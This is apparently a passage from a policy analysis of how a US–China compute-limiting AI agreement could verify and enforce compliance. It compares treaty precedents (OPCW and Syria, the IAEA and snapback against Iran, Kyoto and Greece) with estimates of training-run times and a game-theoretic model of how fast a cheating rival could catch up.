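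These timetables are largely untested. Wasil and colleagues noted in November 2024 that the test-ban treaty had still not entered into force, so no state had been able to use its inspection procedure. There is no public record of a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention either. The OPCW (2025), which carries out the convention, recalled in a July 2025 note on readiness that its member states had asked it to be better prepared for one.

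A state has to request an investigation. In October 2025, the director-general of the OPCW (2025) told its Executive Council that the staff cannot start one themselves, however credible an allegation of chemical weapons use may be. The accusing state must name the suspect and risk a report that finds no violation, which would strengthen the suspect's position. This may partly explain why governments have not used the procedure.

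On 14 April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria in response to a chemical attack in Douma a week earlier, without first requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested one instead of bombing, and questions its choice of one of the targets. The inspection procedure had deadlines in hours, but the three governments in the coalition preferred to rely on their own evidence. Negotiators of a compute agreement cannot assume that a fast procedure will persuade an angry government to wait.

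### How certain the deciding body must be

Under both treaties, the inspectors report the facts and how much access they had, and the council then considers whether a breach occurred. Neither treaty's inspection article specifies how sure the council must be. Many domestic courts have fixed standards, such as "more likely than not" in civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. A compute agreement would do better to set a different standard for each step than to adopt one of these throughout.

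The earlier formula p > F / (F + W) explains why. For an inspection, F is the harm from disrupting an innocent site for a few days. If W, the harm from delay, is 20 times as large, A should request an inspection once it thinks cheating is about 5% likely. The single alarm in the invented example, correct 8% of the time, would be enough. A sanction that might destroy the agreement could require the earlier example's 90% certainty, and two independent alarms, which raise the probability to 89%, would not quite be enough.

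The required evidence also depends on what counts as a breach. A chip count can prove that a cluster was undeclared, but inspectors must infer the size of a training run from logs, power readings and rerun computations. If the undeclared cluster is itself a breach, as in MIRI's drafts, the council can require strong proof and still find violations. If the treaty bans only the training run, the same standard could let many violators escape.

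Sometimes the accused state controls the missing evidence. Both treaties oblige an inspected state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. If it withholds access to part of a site, it must try to answer the concern in another way. Baker and colleagues go further and suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a breach. The second option is easier to apply, because the council must establish only that the state refused. However, a state might also refuse in order to protect a legitimate secret.

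### Showing the evidence without giving away secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention calls its compromise "managed access". An inspected state may remove papers, cover sensitive equipment and limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain substances are present. It may also cover its computers and log them off. Computers are usually incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, but they are the main evidence in the warehouse, so B could hide almost everything relevant while following rules copied from the convention.

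Other parts of managed access would transfer better. The convention lets inspectors choose a percentage of buildings at random, and they could choose racks of chips or segments of a workload log in the same way. The limited chemical test resembles the yes-or-no compliance test that Baker and colleagues propose. A single yes or no reveals very little about B's model, whereas they warn that even a few kilobytes of output might reveal an algorithm or some training data. But if the answer is no, B will want to know why, and the council will want to know whether the test was faulty. Either side may then have to accept the release of more information.

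The accuser also has secrets to protect. Suppose A learned about the warehouse from an engineer there. If A tells the council this, B may identify the engineer, but if A keeps the source secret, the other members have only A's word. To protect staff who report to inspectors, Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing every employee for the same length of time, so that whistleblowers don't stand out by staying longer.

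The two treaties require different amounts of disclosure. A request under the Chemical Weapons Convention must include "all appropriate information" behind the concern, which leaves the accuser some discretion, while the test-ban protocol requires "all data upon which the request is based". The test-ban treaty also requires technical evidence, either from its own monitoring stations or from national equipment such as satellites, so an informant's report would not be enough. That rule is reasonable for nuclear explosions, which a global network of sensors can detect. A training run leaves no comparable signal, so a compute agreement with the same rule would exclude some of its most useful evidence.

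A can avoid much of the problem by using its intelligence only to choose which site to inspect. The inspectors then collect new evidence that every member of the council can examine, so the engineer's report never has to serve as proof. This is a strong argument for inspecting before making a finding. The argument fails if the accused can block the inspection, because A then has only evidence that it believes but cannot show.

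The inspection report creates one more conflict between secrecy and speed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the staff to keep confidential information out of it. The staff decide whether to agree, and keep the detailed evidence in a protected appendix. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspected state has 48 hours to comment, and its comments are attached to the report. Forty-eight hours would suit a compute agreement better, but B's lawyers and engineers would have only two days to check whether the draft reveals anything about a model that may have taken B's companies years to develop.

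## Who declares a breach, and what happens when they cannot agree

Suppose inspectors report that State B's warehouse holds 10,000 chips, which ran near full load for three weeks. B can accept these figures and still deny a breach, using arguments that more measurements would not settle. It may claim that an exemption covered the work, that the warehouse belongs to a declared site next door, or that State A broke the agreement first and so released B from its obligations.

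Some agreements let a council of governments decide whether a state is in breach. Others leave the decision to a panel whose members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, or let each state decide for itself. Agreements also need a default rule for when a vote fails or is never held, and that rule will probably matter most to a state under suspicion.

Outsiders usually have no role in treaties between two powers, even as inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. The paper recommends a neutral secretariat for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because governments find it harder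 to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. These figures cover only who inspects. Governments tend to guard the power to declare a breach even more closely.

### Syria loses its vote

In March 2017, aircraft dropped sarin and chlorine on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in three attacks that affected at least 106 people. The fact-finding mission of the OPCW, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations could name culprits, and had already blamed the Syrian government for other attacks. But the investigation needed the UN Security Council to renew its mandate, and it ended in November 2017 after Russia vetoed a renewal.

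In June 2018, the OPCW's member states used the Conference of the States Parties, where no country has a veto, to tell the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators. Without this move to a different body, the case would have stopped at fact-finding.

The new investigation team reported on 8 April 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" Syria had carried out the three attacks. It was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member state, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020).

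The accusation alone brought Syria no penalty. Under the convention, the Executive Council first asks a state to correct the problem within a set time, which requires the votes of two-thirds of its 41 members, or 28. On 9 July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. AFP's *Syria warned by chemical warfare watchdog over sarin attacks* (2020) reports that only Russia, China and Iran voted against.

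The director-general wrote to Syria on 20 July to offer help and received no reply. On 14 October he reported in the OPCW's two-page *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) that Syria had completed none of the three measures. The Council had worded each demand so that the staff could answer yes or no on whether Syria had met it, and had decided in advance that a negative report would send the case to the Conference.

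| Step | Date | Days after the investigators' report |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators name Syria | 8 April 2020 | 0 |
| Council sets a 90-day limit | 9 July 2020 | 92 |
| Director-general reports no measure completed | 14 October 2020 | 189 |
| Conference suspends Syria's rights | 21 April 2021 | 378 |

The Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office, a decision that required two-thirds of the votes cast. Eighty-seven countries voted in favour (AFP, *Chemical weapons watchdog votes to suspend Syria's rights*, 2021) and 15, including China and Russia, voted against (CCTV+, *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons*, 2021). The OPCW had not previously suspended a member's rights since it began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021). Syria's delegate told the Conference that the decision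 rested on false reports, according to TASS.

In the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the Conference also reasoned that a country that used chemical weapons in 2017 cannot have declared and destroyed its whole stock. Similarly, if State B released a model too large for its declared clusters to have trained, the model would be evidence of an undeclared training run.

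Syria had 90 of the 378 days to correct the breach. Another 281 days were spent waiting for the Council and the Conference to make decisions. The investigators' report had come three years after the attacks. In 378 days, the chips in the warehouse could perform about 130 times the computation that MIRI's drafts allow in one training run.

The procedure prevented Syria's allies from protecting it because they could not gather a third of the votes. Allies of the United States or China might have succeeded, since many more governments depend on those two countries for trade or security. The sanction was also mild. Syria's treaty obligations continued, the Assad government never met the three demands, and the Council restored the country's rights in July 2026 after a new government had begun to cooperate, as Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

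### A finding against Iran, without a referral

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, divides the work in a similar way. Under Article XII.C of its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states that decides by a majority of the votes cast. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and must report the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The statute sets no deadline for the Board's report to the Council.

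From 2019, the IAEA asked Iran to explain uranium particles found by inspectors at undeclared locations. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the agency's Board passed five resolutions urging Iran to cooperate. The director-general's report of 31 May 2025 concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places that the agency linked to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s.

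On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), finds that Iran's repeated failure to cooperate was itself a breach, and that the agency could not verify whether nuclear material had gone to weapons. The Board did not accuse Iran of building a weapon, but it could prove the failure to cooperate by listing the questions Iran had left unanswered. Baker and colleagues' idea of treating refusal as a breach would work the same way in an AI agreement.

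The Board then postponed its report to the Security Council, saying it would address the report's "timing and content" later. In the same resolution, it supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States, which a referral might have ended. A year later the Board voted again, by 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions. It regretted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had not corrected the breach, and again left the timing of the report open.

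Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding, and the fighting lasted until 24 June. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities on 21 June, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Neither government waited for the Board to complete its procedure. The timing does not show that the finding caused Israel's attack, since an operation of that size takes much longer than a day to plan.

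The strikes did not make verification easier. In November 2025, the agency reported that it had no information on the state of Iran's enriched uranium as of 18 October. By June 2026, its inspectors had gone nearly a year without access to the material. If State A bombed the warehouse, it might stop a training run, but it could also bury the chips and logs that would have shown whether there was one.

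### How snapback reverses the veto

Another procedure for Iran needed no finding from the Board. In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed this deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and provided for ending the earlier UN sanctions.

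Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its resolutions, so Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions if Iran broke the 2015 nuclear deal. The negotiators avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so that a veto would bring the sanctions back. As with the WTO's reverse consensus rule, a failure to agree favours the complainant.

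The deal and the resolution together set out these steps:

1. A participant that believes another is not keeping its commitments refers the matter to the Joint Commission, in which all the participants sit. The commission has 15 days.
2. If that fails, foreign ministers get 15 days. An advisory board can consider the matter during the same period, or instead of the ministers. Each side names one member, the third is independent, and their opinion is not binding.
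3. The commission has five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. A complainant that is still dissatisfied may stop performing its own commitments. It may also notify the Security Council that it believes there is "significant non-performance".
5. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. Otherwise the old sanctions return.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) explains the first four steps. These take up to 35 days unless the participants agree to extend them, and the Council stage adds 30 days, for a total of 65. The Council's president must submit a resolution if no member does so within ten days, a rule recalled in the 2025 draft on the Jewish Virtual Library.

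That resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto. Britain or France could therefore accuse Iran and then veto the only decision that would stop the sanctions from returning. Iran's friends on the Council could not block the sanctions with a veto, because the sanctions return if the resolution fails. No one has to establish that Iran broke the deal. The advisory board comes closest to doing so, but the complainant may ignore its opinion.

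### The sanctions return in September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) first triggered the dispute steps on 14 January 2020. A chart by Iran Watch shows that the talks were soon extended, and that the extension became indefinite on 4 February. The E3 did not go to the Security Council for another five and a half years.

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the right to restore the sanctions would expire with it. If the E3 had restarted the whole procedure on 28 August, the day they notified the Council, the 65 days would have ended on 1 November. They would have had to start by 14 August to be sure of finishing in time. They relied instead on the complaint from 2020.

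On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Council to continue Iran's sanctions relief; nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution fell five votes short, so the result did not depend on a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months and lost by the same margin. A later United Nations briefing confirms that the Secretariat treated the old sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

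The dispute over Iran was about whether it had an excuse for exceeding the nuclear deal's limits and whether the E3 had followed the procedure. The scale of Iran's nuclear activity was not really in doubt, because IAEA inspectors had verified uranium enriched to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and a stockpile nearly 50 times the permitted size.

Before the E3 notified the Security Council, Russia's UN mission argued in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Polyanskiy, 2025) that a state may do so only after completing the dispute steps. The mission added that the Joint Commission had never decided to start those steps, and that the participants had not agreed that the E3's attempt in 2020 was valid. Iran wrote to the UN that the process had been "neither recognized by all participants nor fully exhausted". China opposed the E3's plan because it would undermine diplomacy,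 and later joined Russia and Iran in calling the notification legally and procedurally flawed.

Polyanskiy also said the deal does not explain how the process starts, when the countdown begins, whether weekends count, or how the commission moves from one stage to the next. These gaps were real, and the E3's indefinite extension had made them worse. Because the extension had no end date, the E3 could say the 2020 complaint was still open, and Russia could say it was unfinished.

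Russia's remedy would have required the participants' consensus to start the dispute steps. Iran could then have blocked them, which the negotiators had designed snapback to prevent. The British representative, by contrast, told the Council that the resolution required only a notification. On that reading, a complainant could skip the 35 days of talks that the deal places before the notification.

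Russia also objected that a state which breaks an agreement cannot enforce it. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and the E3 had kept sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023. Polyanskiy argued that Iran's violations were a lawful response to the other side's. The E3 replied that the conditions for snapback had been met. The Security Council's vote did not settle these arguments, because the Council was voting only on whether to continue the sanctions relief.

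An earlier dispute concerned who had the right to trigger snapback. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States claimed that Resolution 2231 gave it a "fixed right" to start the process, although it had left the deal two years earlier. The sanctions did not return that time.

Russia and China still deny that the old UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025. After the vote on 26 September, the Russian representative declared that there had been no snapback and would be none (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the Council, reported in June that the two countries still maintained that Resolution 2231 had expired, while the E3 maintained that the sanctions were in force.

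In March 2026, Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee that oversees these sanctions. They lost 11 to 2, with two abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). But in September the committee still had no chair, and nobody had reappointed its panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

The automatic rule worked as intended in the Council, where delay could not stop sanctions on Iran from returning, but it could not settle whether the conditions for using it had been met. An AI agreement with a similar rule should name someone, such as the official who keeps the treaty's records, to certify within a day that a notification is valid. It should also include a procedure for ending the sanction. Polyanskiy pointed out that Resolution 2231 has no provision for lifting the restored sanctions, so any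 permanent member could veto their removal.

### Greece and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Its members adopted compliance rules in 2005 (Decision 27/CMP.1). Teams of experts reviewed each country's reports. If they found a problem that the country did not resolve, the problem went to a body called the enforcement branch, without any government having to make an accusation.

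The parties elected the branch's ten members, but the members served as individuals. They tried to reach consensus. If they couldn't, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries, so neither group could find a country in breach without support from the other.

The rules also fixed the consequences in advance, and once the branch found a breach, it had to apply the one listed. A country that exceeded its emissions limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. A country whose accounts didn't meet the standards could not take part in emissions trading until it corrected them.

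Greece was the first country that the enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee found in breach. In 2007, reviewers doubted that the Greek system for estimating emissions would keep working after new staff took responsibility for it. The question reached the committee at the end of that year. Greece submitted a written defence and had a hearing, and on 17 April 2008 the branch found it in non-compliance and suspended it from emissions trading. Greece reorganised the system, experts reviewed it again, and the branch restored the country's eligibility on 13 November.

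The finding against Greece came about three and a half months after the experts' report, while Syria's suspension took more than a year. Greece's case moved faster partly because a standing panel worked to fixed deadlines. It was also an easier case, because Greece was accused of unreliable bookkeeping, which a government can admit to and address by hiring better staff.

Kyoto's default rule favoured the accused country. A country became eligible for emissions trading 16 months after it filed its initial report, unless the branch found a problem. The experts and the branch therefore had to finish within that time to keep a country out.

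The Kyoto Protocol's compliance system was weaker against a country willing to leave. Canada's emissions were far above its limit when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and it left before the enforcement branch could apply the penalty. The penalties' legal force was also doubtful, because Article 18 of the protocol allowed binding consequences only through an amendment, which the parties never adopted.

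### What happens without a decision

| Procedure | Who decides | What stops a sanction | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (Syria) | The Council asks for correction and the Conference suspends rights, each by two-thirds | More than a third of the votes | The accused keeps its rights |
| IAEA Board (Iran) | 35 governments, by a majority of votes cast | Half of the votes, or postponing the referral | No finding, or a finding that goes no further |
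| Snapback (Iran) | Each participant, for itself | Nine votes in the Security Council and no veto | Sanctions return after 30 days |
| Kyoto (Greece) | Ten individuals, by three-quarters and a majority of both groups | More than a quarter of the votes, or half of either group | The country may trade emissions after 16 months |

A default rule determines who gains from delay. The accused benefits under the rule in the Syrian case if the meeting ends without agreement, whereas under snapback the accuser benefits and the accused has to find nine votes.

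A deadlock can be weak evidence of cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that State A thinks there is a 30% chance State B is cheating, and that B would stall the council in 80% of cases if guilty and in 20% if innocent, to protect its companies. If B stalls, the probability of cheating rises to 63%. That would justify an inspection under most estimates of the downsides, but not a sanction that requires 90% certainty. The numbers would change with the default rule. If a deadlock led to punishment, B would have a strong reason to avoid one, and A could cause one by refusing to agree to anything.

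### A compute agreement between two powers

One option is to let the United States and China each veto a finding, as in MIRI's coalition draft. A veto would make both more willing to sign and protect either from a false finding. Without a veto, other states might still be unable to enforce a finding against a nuclear-armed state that rejects it. Governments accepted a similar bargain in the UN Charter, which gives the Security Council's permanent members a veto.

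But if B vetoes the finding, A must give up or act alone. The agreement could limit the damage by exempting the inspectors' report from the veto. In the Syrian case, the investigators published their conclusions before any council voted, so other governments could judge the evidence themselves. B could then block an official finding but could not hide the facts from A's allies or B's trading partners.

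An automatic sanction would remove B's power to stall. If A's complaint took effect after 30 days unless both states agreed otherwise, B could not block it by rejecting inspectors or leaving a seat empty. A could also carry out the sanction without help from third countries, by suspending its own limits. The UN sanctions on Iran were harder to enforce because they depended on Russia and China applying them.

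However, A would not need any proof. It could send a notification based on a rumour, refuse to withdraw it, and then be free of its obligations. This amounts to a right to leave the agreement at 30 days' notice, whereas Finke recommends four months and MIRI's drafts require 12 months. In a dispute between two equals, there would also be no council whose other members could make a false accusation more politically damaging to the accuser.

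The parties could instead tie the automatic step to a fact that inspectors certify, such as a site staying closed for 24 hours after a valid request or a hall holding more undeclared chips than the limit. Wagman proposes something similar. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, including unusual increases in computing, and specified development work would slow or stop when the signs appeared. Nobody would have to declare either side guilty. The two governments would still argue about whether a sign had appeared, but engineers could check by repeating the measurement.

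Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want automatic triggers, because states tend not to request challenge inspections when a violator has a powerful patron. Their triggers would start inspections rather than sanctions, so a false alarm would do less harm. The same instruments could trigger both if the agreement required stronger evidence for sanctions.

A neutral panel gives the accused state a hearing and gives the accuser a decision that the accused cannot veto. Greece accepted such a decision from people it had not chosen. The United States and China might do so on narrow questions, such as whether a declaration was complete, if the consequences were modest and fixed. Either country seems much less likely to let outsiders decide whether its rival may abandon the agreement.

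The composition of the panel would matter more than its legal powers. Kyoto's voting rule could not be copied directly, because requiring a majority of each side's appointees would give B's appointees a veto. If the panel had one member from each side and a neutral third, as on the Iranian deal's advisory board, the neutral member would decide every case in which the other two supported their own governments. Each state would have a strong reason to fight over that appointment.

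The two governments could choose candidates for the third member before any dispute. For example, they might agree on a list of 15 names, let each side strike out five when a case begins, and draw the third member by lot from those left. If one side refused to take part, its five strikes would lapse and the draw would go ahead. Neither government could be sure who would judge its first case, which might make the list easier to agree on. Each would also have to trust that the other had not bribed or threatened anyone on the list.

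The panel would still need a default rule for when it misses its deadline, and the right rule depends on the alleged breach. If the inspectors counted 10,000 undeclared chips, their report could become the finding after a few days unless the panel rejected it. B would then gain nothing by stalling, and there would be little risk of a wrong finding. If the inspectors had inferred a forbidden training run from power readings and incomplete logs, a missed deadline should not be enough to find B in breach. The panel would have to decide, and A would need some protection in the meantime.

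## How long the check may take before a response comes too late

A deadline for the deciding body helps State A only if A can still respond usefully when the deadline expires. If the suspected training run has finished by then, it can't be stopped. If State B has already overtaken A, a response may no longer restore A's position. A run can finish within days, whereas overtaking a rival probably takes months, so a procedure can be too slow to stop the run but still fast enough for A to respond before B overtakes it.

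### How long a forbidden run takes

Rearranging the earlier formula for FLOP gives the length of a run:

time = FLOP / (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved)

The definitions in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, rate an H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second. The table assumes 40% of that speed. It covers the two limits in MIRI's drafts, which are 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model and 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run, as well as a larger run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

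| H100 chips | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

At 40% of peak speed, a site with more than about 5,800 chips can therefore finish the whole run within the five days that MIRI's drafts give the accused state to provide clarification. For further training of an existing model, a site needs only about 580 chips to cross the limit in that time.

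If the chips ran closer to their full rated speed, there would be even less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²² FLOP on 16 H100s takes about a week, which implies that the chips run at close to full speed. At 40% of that speed, the same run takes 18 days. At full speed, the 10,000 chips in the warehouse would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. A negotiator who wants a deadline that works against a capable cheat should plan for closer to 28 hours than the 2.9 days in the table.

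An order to stop a run can still be useful when it comes late. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the warehouse for 292 days, so inspectors who stopped it on day 30 would prevent about nine-tenths of it. A late stop offers more protection if the danger starts far above the limit than if it starts near it.

Better algorithms would also shrink the margin. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued in secret, a model that would take the warehouse 292 days to train could take 97 days a year later and 32 days the year after that. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2. Algorithmic progress is one reason MIRI's drafts restrict research as well as training.

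Article IV of both drafts separately requires a state that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it, even if no council has found a breach. The run may resume only with the supervising body's approval. This rule should work against a company that hides a run from its own government, but it has no deadline and offers little help when the government itself is hiding the run.

### How quickly a rival can catch up

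The time available to answer a breach depends on how much the cheating state gains in the meantime. Arms control negotiators faced the same problem. In 1989, a US government assessment of the START nuclear treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, applies this idea to AI. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind it that have both agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. While both comply, the gap between them stays the same.

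If the follower secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused, the catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer.

If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the calculation would be simple:

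catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its initial progress from its own research. In Gan's example, diffusion supplies 81% of the initial progress, so u is about 4.4 and the formula gives roughly 16 months. The full model gives 12 months, because the follower's research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models to help with it.

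The starting figure of 12 months is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and fitted the follower's research speed and diffusion rate to match both figures. The model uses these inputs to calculate how the catch-up time changes during the pause.

The follower's catch-up time falls as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that waits before cheating therefore starts with more research capacity and has the same distance to cover. It needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheats after two years.

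An agreement that also froze the stock of chips would largely remove this problem, because growth in that stock is the only thing in the model that shortens the catch-up time while both countries comply. MIRI's drafts would monitor new chips but would not generally stop their production.

A fixed deadline for detecting violations can become too long as the follower needs less time to catch up with the leader. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to discover any secret advance within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader about six weeks before the discovery.

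### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus the response delay, which is the time the leader needs to restart its own development after an alarm. If the catch-up time is 12 months and restarting takes two, the alarm has to come within ten months.

Inspectors can't guarantee when an alarm will come, so Gan treats it as a matter of chance. In his model, m is the average number of findings per month while one country is cheating. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is

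1 − e^(−mw)

He then assigns each country an illustrative payoff for each outcome:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries comply | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A country that complies gets 2.5, before paying for monitoring. If it cheats, it gets 3.2 when nobody catches it in time and 1.0 when its rival finds out and restarts. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%. That requires

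m ≥ ξ / w

where ξ measures how tempting a secret advance is. In this example it is ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)], or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, deterrence needs 0.0319 findings per month, or on average one finding for every 31 months of cheating. If the window shrinks by half, the parties need twice as much monitoring.

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, the difference between its payoff when both comply and its payoff when they race. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times m, the number of findings per month, so neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings per month. At that rate, deterring cheating requires a response window of at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the actual window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

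If the leader can respond instantly, the agreement can hold until month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months. With a response delay of one month, it can hold only until month 14.8, and with a delay of two months, only until month 10.9. Each month of delay therefore shortens the time the agreement can hold by about four months.

Even an agreement that passes this test does not protect the leader very well. A country that cheated anyway would avoid timely detection 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings per month, roughly 3.5 times what the parties would pay for. Gan's condition therefore concerns whether a calculating government would expect to gain from cheating. A government that wants to be nearly certain of catching its rival would need a longer window or much cheaper monitoring.

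### How much time remains for a procedure

Gan's response delay covers only the time needed to restart development, but a real agreement would also need time for clarification, inspection and a finding. Including these steps in the delay goes beyond Gan's paper, but it gives a rough time budget. If the restart itself takes no time, the procedure after an alarm in the example can last at most the catch-up time minus the critical window of 6.89 months.

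| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Time left for procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.1 months |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.4 months |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.7 months |
| 18 | 7.10 | 6 days |
| 24 | 5.74 | None |

The procedure can't use the whole catch-up time because the alarm may come long after the cheating starts. The parties need to allow 6.89 months for inspectors to have a sufficient chance of noticing the cheating.

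The 240-day timetable from the WTO lumber dispute is 7.9 months, which is longer than the check may take even on the first day of the pause. It would leave only 4.1 months to respond, and each country would lose about 2.5 from the monitoring needed to deter cheating, more than the 1.5 it would gain.

From about month 15 of the pause, paying for more monitoring would not help either, because the 240-day procedure would take longer than the follower needs to catch up. Even if inspectors raised the alarm on the day the cheating began, the follower would overtake the leader before the procedure ended.

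Some of the other procedures described earlier would be fast enough for part of the pause. The dates in this table are interpolated between Gan's catch-up times.

| Procedure | Length | Fits the budget until about |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty, from a request for clarification to the first inspection report | 33 days | Month 14 |
| Iran snapback, from a complaint to the return of sanctions | 65 days | Month 10 |
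| Kyoto Protocol, from the experts' report to the finding against Greece | 3.5 months | Month 5 |
| WTO lumber timetable | 240 days | Never |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from the report on Syria to its suspension | 378 days | Never |

The comparison is rough because the procedures cover different steps. The 33 days under the test-ban treaty end with a first report, after which the council would still have to decide whether a breach occurred. In the Greek and Syrian cases, the count starts only after the experts finished their work. A procedure that takes one or two months could still fit into roughly the first year of Gan's example, but one that allows a long appeal before any response could not.

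If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause and the alarm came within four months, the leader could still complete the 240-day procedure and restart before the follower caught up. But the follower decides whether to cheat before anyone knows when the alarm will come, so a procedure that needs such an early alarm makes cheating more attractive.

The parties can gain time for procedure by shortening the critical window. If monitoring cost half as much, the window would be 3.45 months, leaving about 3.4 more months for procedure at every date. Even then, the 240 days would fit only for about the first two months of the pause. Gan also considers an agreement that commits both countries to the same safety research, with verification. This would make cooperation more valuable, shorten the critical window to 5.44 months, and add about a month and a half for procedure. Temporarily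 pausing the suspected cluster could add more time by slowing the follower's progress.

Faster detection would help even more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that provide nearly real-time evidence of compliance. To succeed, a cheating state would then have to gain a decisive advantage before the other side could react, perhaps within hours. If such chips worked and were affordable, the parties could use most of the catch-up time for procedure instead of waiting to detect a violation.

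However, hardware that enforces rules can also delay the response. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a state that had secretly learned to circumvent the restrictions on its chips could gain time, because the complying state would have to find out how to disable the restrictions on its own chips before it could restart.

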